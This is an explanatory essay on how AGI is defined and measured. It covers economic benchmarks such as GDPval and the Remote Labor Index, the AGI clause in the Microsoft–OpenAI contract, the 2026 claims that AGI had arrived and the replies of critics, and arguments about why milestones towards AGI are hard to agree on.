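"Economically valuable" causes the most trouble, because prices change when machines take over a job. If an AI system starts translating documents for almost nothing, translators' wages fall, some translators move to other jobs, and translation becomes a smaller part of the economy. A system that we keep comparing with the current economy may never outperform people at most valuable work, because people keep moving to whatever it can't do. If we instead fix a list of jobs in advance, the list goes out of date. Most American workers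 in 1800 worked on farms, so a list made then would have been mostly farm work. Machines now do most of that work, but nobody considers farm machinery a step towards AGI.

Freelance work is already changing in this way. *Work at the Frontier*, which OpenAI produced with the freelance marketplace Upwork in November 2026, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work.

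*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a good argument that a fixed list would be enough. It points out that electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but could not do the jobs those people moved on to. A system that could do *all* current remote work, without having overfitted to those tasks, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared. That seems right, but the argument is less convincing for the Charter's "most", because the remaining jobs might be the ones that require those skills.

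### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed a similar standard in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), thirteen years before the Charter. His employment test measures the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so the test covers physical work as well as office work.

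A fraction is more useful than the Charter's "most", because people can follow progress without agreeing on a threshold. Nilsson also wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each. The Charter's plural "systems" leaves open whether a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, would together count as AGI.

The employment test sets a lower standard for quality than the Charter, requiring acceptable work rather than work that is better than people's. Measurements of real tasks show that the choice of standard makes a large difference.

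### Two ways to measure work

Nobody has run the employment test on the whole economy, but two projects from autumn 2025 cover parts of it. The first, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From these, the OpenAI team chose 44 mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a medical equipment customer. Other experts compared an AI system's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison.

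Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) mostly from finished projects they bought from freelancers, along with the client's brief and files. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements and 3D models of jewellery. An AI agent gets the brief and files, and three people decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

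| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, of which experts graded 220 | 240 projects |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | About 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| A success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | A reasonable client would accept it as at least as good |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

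The February figures come from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). The RLI score has since risen sharply. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave Anthropic's Fable 5 15.8%, nearly double the next best model's score. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had earlier reported 16.1%, based on the 218 projects the team could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no margin of error, but with about 240 projects, a score of 15.8% is consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 21%.

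The percentage also depends on whether we count projects or money. Manus, the best agent when the benchmark launched, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these paid less than average, so it would have earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%. The difference hardly mattered in 2025 because both percentages were tiny, but it could decide whether a future system has passed the halfway mark.

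### Why the two scores are so far apart

In the same month, the best AI systems matched or beat professionals on about three-quarters of GDPval tasks and 4% of RLI projects. The most likely reason is that GDPval tasks mostly call for research and writing, while RLI projects mostly call for visual or audio work, and current models are much worse at producing and checking images, video and 3D designs than text. One agent, for example, delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Before RLI's launch, evaluators found that about 18% of the agents' submissions contained corrupted or empty files and 36% were incomplete.

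Brand and Burnham also point to the length of the projects, but later results make this less convincing. On GDPval, models do worse on tasks that take people longer. On RLI, the Center for AI Safety found no such decline. Models finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

RLI's early scores were low partly because the agents were poorly equipped. In the first tests, they had an hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized their work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The better setup must therefore account for some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the setup, so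 poor equipment can't explain most of the gap with GDPval.

Stricter grading doesn't obviously explain it either, since both projects count a success only when the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. But that standard counts a lot of usable work as failure. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to recheck a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the experts rated only about 29% of its answers as bad or catastrophic. Most of the others were usable but not as good as the professional's. If the sample was typical, GPT-5's work was usable on roughly four-fifths of all tasks, although its win rate was only 39%. So GPT-5 does about twice as well by Nilsson's "acceptably" as by the Charter's "outperform".

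Speed and cost make "outperform" even less clear. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the experts and about 474 times cheaper, but someone has to check its work and redo whatever isn't good enough. The experts took an average of 404 minutes per task working alone. With GPT-5, the expected time is about 360 minutes, only 11% less. That includes about 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for checking its work, and an average of 246 for redoing the 61% of tasks it lost. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the experts would have been faster working alone. These estimates leave out the damage from serious mistakes, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic.

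Scores also depend on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until its results on older models matched theirs. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people had given it 6.25%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but judging this work requires the same skills with professional software that the models lack. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude, which a judge would discover only by opening the file.

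Neither project measures whether a system meets the Charter's definition. Both leave out physical work and most of the conversation that surrounds a job, such as finding out what a client really wants. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, and GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all American wages, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can do "most" paid work. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such tests to change jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending more time delegating and checking.

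### When a contract depended on AGI

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and later had a licence to its models and a share of its revenue. In 2023, OpenAI wrote in a public description of its structure that the licence and other commercial terms covered only technology from before AGI. OpenAI repeated the Charter's definition and said that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

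This arrangement gave someone the authority to settle the question, like the authority a client has when an architect designs a house. But the clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, because its most advanced systems would then fall outside the licence. Microsoft had the opposite interest. The Charter's wording was vague enough for the two companies to disagree about whether AGI had been reached, and a court would have had little basis for deciding between them.

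In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit, the maximum that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. The figure makes sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's technology until that technology could earn enough to pay the investors everything they were owed. It also favoured Microsoft, since OpenAI was losing money and was far from making $100 billion in profit.

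As Marcus's iPhone example shows, a company could pass the profit test without having AGI. It could also fail despite having AGI, if it gave away a system able to do every job. The test is also less exact than it looks, because accountants can add up past profits, but judging whether a system is *capable* of generating $100 billion requires a forecast.

The companies changed the terms again on 28 October 2025, requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This weakened OpenAI's power to decide in its own favour, but the published terms gave the panel no criterion to apply. The experts would still have had to decide what "most" and "outperform" meant.

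The October agreement also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run until 2032 and include systems built after AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) announced that the revenue payments would instead continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets this phrase as the end of the AGI clause. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of its revenue, up to an undisclosed cap. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

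With fixed dates, Microsoft no longer has to worry that a declaration of AGI will stop the payments, and OpenAI has a limit on what it owes and can sell its products through other cloud providers. The 2030 date is easy to check, but it doesn't measure what AI can do. The April announcement doesn't mention the expert panel or the confidential research methods, so it's unclear whether a declaration of AGI would still affect Microsoft's access to those methods.

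## Does any current system count as AGI?

In February 2026, *Nature* published an essay arguing that AGI already exists. Its authors are Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields are philosophy, data science and linguistics. In September, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive made similar claims about a newer model. Other well-informed people looked at much the same evidence and said "almost" or "not yet".

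### The argument in Nature

Chen and three colleagues start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They point out that we say people have general intelligence even though nobody knows everything, masters every task or avoids mistakes. According to Erika Johnson's summary of the essay for the University of California, they therefore don't require AGI to be perfect, master every field, have a humanlike mind or show superhuman ability.

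The next step concerns evidence. We don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand something. We judge by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues want the same rule for machines. They admit that no single test is decisive and that any exact threshold is arbitrary, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on a philosophy news site. Instead they sort the evidence into three tiers:

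- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- expert level: gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- superhuman level: revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make

In their view, leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

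They answer most objections by pointing to a person with the same limitation. They respond to the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories. They compare models' lack of bodies to Stephen Hawking's physical limitations, which did not make him less intelligent. They accept that models need far more examples than a child does, but argue that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who took one. The chess argument contradicts Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

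The tiers are the weakest part of the argument. In people, expert achievement is good evidence of ordinary ability, because anyone who can win a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation. A model with uneven abilities can reach the expert tier in several fields and still lack an ability that every schoolchild has, as GPT-5 did when it scored zero for storing new memories. Passing a harder test therefore doesn't show that a machine would pass the easier ones, and a definition that requires "almost all" tasks includes the easy ones.

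Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous article, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans. They could reply that moving about isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to say which tasks are cognitive, which their definition doesn't specify.

### The premises that critics dispute

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they dispute the definition of AGI, the use of benchmarks as evidence, and the inference of intelligence from behaviour.

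Some argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations, and that others have since weakened it to mean good test scores or economically useful work. They are right that learning and novelty were central to the 2007 definitions. But the economic definition isn't a recent weakening, as Gubrud's 1997 wording shows.

They object to benchmarks because developers train systems for the tests, so high scores may not carry over to real life. They cite medical models that still answer correctly when key information is missing, but become unstable after small changes to the questions. They also cite economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. The medical example is better evidence, because slow productivity growth could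 result from unreliable AI systems or from companies taking years to reorganize around them.

On behaviour, Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen. Nobody concludes that the pigeons can reason abstractly. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same reliability ratings as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a confident rating.

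The news study is a good argument for more careful tests, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence, because misplaced confidence is itself a behaviour. Researchers found it by watching what the models did when the evidence was poor.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a stronger argument in the comments on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, would behave just like an intelligent person without being intelligent. So intelligence can't consist of behaviour, and when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know about what produced it. We know that other people have brains like ours. We also know that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, which gives another possible explanation for the models' humanlike answers.

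Chen and colleagues can accept most of this, because they treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, not as its definition. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the alternative explanation fits the behaviour. It fits fluent conversation fairly well, since the training data is full of conversations, but it fits Astra's later success on ARC-AGI-3 less well. Designers made that test's hidden games unlike existing ones, so a system can't look up the rules.

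### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said people might look back in a few years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

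Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman said that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman had also described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing".

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman was less specific about the model, expecting the industry to cross most people's threshold for AGI around Astra, perhaps with the model before or after it. He said OpenAI's founders had once imagined a single moment that everyone would recognize, but it hadn't happened that way.

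Brockman was therefore giving a personal opinion and a guess about how people will later see Astra, and he gave no test that could prove either wrong. This is a reasonable way to talk about a vague word, but it is harder to reconcile with the Charter's promise to help a rival that is close to AGI, because nobody can tell when OpenAI has to keep that promise if AGI is a spiritual concept.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared without qualification on X that "AGI has arrived". In the post, reproduced in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he congratulated OpenAI and said that it had trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 were on the way.

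The post doesn't define AGI. Fox Business reports that Huang and Nvidia have previously defined it as earning top scores on professional certifications and standardized tests in a range of fields. By that standard, AGI might be several years old, since OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Huang had already said in March 2026 that AGI was here, according to TechSpot (2026). He later told investors that the milestone was senseless.

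Huang also had a financial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold the chips and had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February. Aguilera Briones argues that such an interest makes a person a poor choice to set the public standard, even though it doesn't make the claim false.

Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Other critics used stricter definitions than Brockman's or none at all. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh says he would be amazed if Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities, and is confident that someone can find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks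 that no definition is stable enough to support the claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### Astra and the older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests proposed long before it existed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by noting that there is no generally accepted test and that neither Brockman nor Huang had named one.

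ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored lower on some other agent tests, with 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

The evidence for two of the most famous tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, came from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. This test is less useful now, because designers can rarely trace any particular output of a large neural network, good or bad, back to their design.

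The AGI Society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Several older tests would be impossible or very slow to run. The coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which Astra can't attempt without a robot. Another requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

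The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalize and check it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

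### Ten tasks and a rule of eight

The comparison also includes ten tasks that Marcus chose with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet at the end of 2024 about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality:

1. Follow a new film and explain its characters, conflicts and plot twists.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
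3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
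10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human help. A system that could do every task except those requiring work at the level of a major prize would complete only seven, so it would need to produce one such work to reach eight. Very few people could do that. The rule of eight is stricter than the definition of AGI that Marcus gave in 2023.

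Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but responded to Huang by pointing to the ten tasks. It argues that several of those tasks look more like superintelligence. That criticism is fair, but the accusation of moving the goalposts is not, because the bet predates both Astra and the definition. Marcus has endorsed two standards of different difficulty, and nobody has yet shown that a system meets either.

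Some of the tasks are also easier to check than others. A computer can verify a formal proof, but people will have to judge whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

### "Almost"

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He points out that this definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. Even by this definition, he considers the model "almost" AGI, or what he calls Jagged AGI.

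Mollick gave the model long, open-ended jobs instead of test questions. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a small keyboard that has no public instructions and wrote six games for it. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce a first issue. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had produced it at the end of a semester, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

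The model's failures were mostly in judgment. Mollick asked for a fun and engaging version of a famously punishing literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first attempt was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes but noticed none of them itself. It also wrote an original research paper on the cost of registering a company. Mollick found the design clever and rated it above what he expects from second-year PhD students. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. The model also didn't register its hypothesis and methods in advance, although Mollick had told it to.

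These trials are better evidence about independent work than a benchmark is, but they are only one expert's impressions of a handful of projects. No human experts did the same jobs for comparison, and Mollick wasn't always sure whether the model had poor taste or he had failed to say what he wanted.

### "Not yet"

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to a Free Press Journal (2026) report on a profile from October. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

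The test has a clear pass mark, since physicists could compare the system's equations with Einstein's. But no leading model can take it, because their training data includes relativity. Someone would have to train a new model on the much smaller amount of text that existed in 1911, and if that model failed, the cause might be the shortage of text rather than a lack of intelligence. The test also doesn't match Hassabis's definition. Nearly every person who has ever lived would fail it, and a system that passed might still be unable to follow a film.

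His colleague Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, also does not think AGI has arrived. Inc. Russia reported in late 2026 that Legg had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

### From AGI to superintelligence

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof filled more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of successful independent checks by 27 November, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognized the proof.

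Elon Musk responded by announcing that superintelligence had arrived, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model had reached it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote only that "superintelligence is arriving," according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). On 1 December, Altman told an audience in Las Vegas that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known in the universe, but ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) doesn't report any claim that AGI had arrived.

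Yann LeCun replied to Musk that there were still no robots that could come close to an untrained eight-year-old, and no cars with level-5 autonomy, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

The driving example is weaker than it seems, because level 5 means driving without human help in all conditions, and a teenager with 20 hours of practice can't do that either. The robots are a better example. If superintelligence means surpassing people "in every way", one thing that an eight-year-old can do and no machine can is enough to refute Musk. The proof is a strong candidate if superintelligence instead means making discoveries that few people could make, which is roughly the third tier of the *Nature* essay. But Alpöge contributed to the proof, so it's hard to say how much Claude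 could have done alone.

### Verdicts by definition

The table below applies the main definitions and tests to the evidence available in December 2026.

| Definition or test | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Met by earlier models: interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games and GPT-5 in 59% of fifteen-minute games |
| Self-understanding, and learning to solve new problems (Goertzel and Pennachin) | Not tested in full: Astra learned unfamiliar games, but there is no agreed test of self-understanding |
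| Almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Met, in their judgment: models perform at expert level in several fields. Critics say this doesn't show general ability |
| Levels of AGI, Competent level | Not tested: Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 and never fixed a list of tasks |
| All the mental abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met by GPT-5, which scored 57%. Later models not tested: the project listed no scores for them in August 2026 |
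| No tasks left that are easy for people but hard for AI (Chollet) | Not tested conclusively: GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, but designers are still looking for such tasks |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not met: the best AI agent completed 15.8% of freelance projects in mid-2026, and machines can't yet do most physical jobs |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not tested as a set: the bet runs until the end of 2027 |
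| As good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer (Mollick) | Not met, but "almost": Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks |
| Rediscovering general relativity (Hassabis) | Not tested: leading models already know the answer |

These verdicts are based on at least five models from three years, so the two rows marked "met" don't show that any one current system meets both standards.

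Aguilera Briones scored evidence from 2024 and 2025 himself and found a similar pattern. The claim that AGI had arrived passed under only one of his six approaches. His verdict on learning is the most outdated, because it relied on ARC-AGI-2 scores that later systems have far surpassed. Anyone repeating the study would find it much harder to reject the claim for lack of learning ability. His verdict under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues still stands, but mainly because it rests on the same old scores.

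Aguilera Briones also explains why the claim he tested sounds more convincing than it is. The comparison with "a well-educated adult" sounds demanding, but it covers only "many" cognitive tasks. Current systems pass that test easily, and a good encyclopedia combined with a calculator might too. The definition in the *Nature* essay replaces "many" with "almost all", which can't be checked without a list of the tasks.

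## Why are there so few agreed milestones on the way to AGI?

There is no established plan for building AGI, so nobody can be sure which results are steps towards it. That makes it hard to agree on *milestones*, the intermediate results that people agree in advance to count as progress towards a goal. NASA had clear milestones for the Moon landing. It first put astronauts in orbit, docked two spacecraft, and sent a crew around the Moon and back. Engineers could name these steps years ahead because each was part of the final trip.

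### A robot in a maze

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) shows how a sensible measure of progress can be misleading. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to reach the exit of a maze before time ran out. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four others showed roughly which way the exit lay. A small neural network used these readings to control the robot's steering and speed.

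Lehman and Stanley used an evolutionary algorithm to find a network that worked. The algorithm tests and scores many networks, then makes new ones by combining and slightly changing those that scored best. In the hard maze, some dead ends led towards the exit, and a robot following the real route had to move away from the exit for part of the way.

They compared two ways of scoring the robots. One rewarded closeness, so a robot scored higher the nearer it was to the exit when time ran out. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded a robot for ending up somewhere new. If *x* is where the robot stopped and μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest places where other robots had stopped, its novelty is

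ρ(*x*) = (dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)) / *k*

A robot gets a low score for stopping in a crowded corner and a high score for reaching an empty corridor, even if the corridor leads away from the exit. As a check, Lehman and Stanley also ran the algorithm with random scores.

| Maze | Solved by rewarding closeness | Solved by rewarding novelty | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
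| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

(A later passage in the paper gives 4 instead of 3 for closeness in the hard maze.) Even in the medium maze, novelty search was about three times as fast, averaging 18,274 trials compared with 56,334.

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the exit worked no better than scoring them at random. Robots that got stuck in a dead end near the exit scored well, so the algorithm kept making more like them and tended to discard robots that set off along the real route, which scored worse. Novelty search stopped rewarding a dead end once enough robots had been there, so robots could score only by going somewhere else, and eventually one reached the exit.

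### How far the lesson applies to research

Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to say in advance which intermediate results lead to it. Chess once looked very close to general intelligence but turned out to be a dead end. A program that guesses the next word in a sentence doesn't look much like a step towards one that can do office work, yet today's language models grew out of such programs. Milestones are easy to mark afterwards, just as anyone can trace a robot's path through a maze once it has reached the exit.

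But the maze had an exit, and AGI has no agreed equivalent. Novelty search ignored the exit when it scored the robots, but it still checked whether each one had stopped within five units of the exit. Without that check, the algorithm could have produced a successful robot and kept searching. A researcher who concluded from the experiment that goals should be ignored would still need a way to recognize success.

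The maze also limited how many new things a robot could do. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could keep scoring points by wandering into new areas outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. AI research is more like the open maze, since people can build endless new systems without learning much about general intelligence. Trials in AI research are also much more expensive. A single run of the maze experiment could test 250,000 robots, while a company can train only a few of its largest models in a year.

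The definition of "new" also relied on some knowledge of the goal. Lehman and Stanley counted two robots as different if they stopped in different places, which makes sense when the goal is a place. When they instead counted robots as different only if they stopped at different distances from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The definition didn't have to be perfect, since recording 200 positions along each robot's path worked about as well as recording only the last. But the researchers still had to decide which differences mattered, and for AGI that means deciding which new abilities are worth having.

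Lehman and Stanley's experiment with novelty search gives a reason to distrust milestones chosen because they look close to the goal, though Lehman and Stanley don't claim that novelty search is better in general.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Even if researchers reached a real milestone on the way to AGI, other people would have to recognize it as one. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no single event will make everyone agree that AGI is near, at least until it's too late to do much about it.

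Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students sitting with the actors were less worried about the fire than about looking foolish.

People who see smoke coming from under a door may wait for others to react before they leave. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than the smoke, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Yudkowsky thinks there is no such signal for AGI, so people who see signs that it is coming each wait for someone else to act first.

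Yudkowsky also doubts that experts could design an alarm for AGI, because even a technology's builders often misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. If experts struggle to say what is still out of reach, they will also struggle to name a result that would show AGI is close.

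Events since 2017 mostly support him. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars among the achievements that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent. Machines have now done all of these to some standard, but people never widely agreed that AGI must be close. The same page says a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could be an alarm if people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard, and people still disagree about how close AGI is.

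But "everyone agrees" is a very high standard, and many people ignore even real fire alarms. Opinion can also change a lot without any single event. In early 2020, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, expected a weak form of AGI in 2050. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, they later brought the date forward to October 2042 and then, within about a year, to January 2026.

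The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has suggested watching for "canaries", early results that would warn us in time to respond. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this works only if the warning comes well before AGI. People would also have to agree on which results count as canaries, and Yudkowsky argues that they don't.

An organization can act without everyone agreeing on milestones if it decides in advance what it will respond to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, recommends concrete triggers for governments to reconsider their plans. These include an AI system completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. An official who follows a rule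 the government has already adopted has much less reason to fear looking foolish.

This deals with the embarrassment, but people still don't know which achievements would indicate AGI. Whoever chooses the trigger may pick one that, like chess, a machine can meet without general intelligence. Several triggers are therefore safer than one, and RAND's would at least give a government useful information even if they turned out to be weak evidence about AGI.

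### Is there a moment to miss?

Yudkowsky fears that people will miss the moment when they should have acted. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that there is such a moment. Their May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AGI is not a milestone*, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and it immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to differ in both respects.

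Their main argument is that AI changes the economy only when people use it. Companies have to turn a model into products, train their staff and reorganize their work, and governments may have to change the law. Electricity and computers took decades to spread. A system could therefore reach any agreed level of ability without changing the economy much right away.

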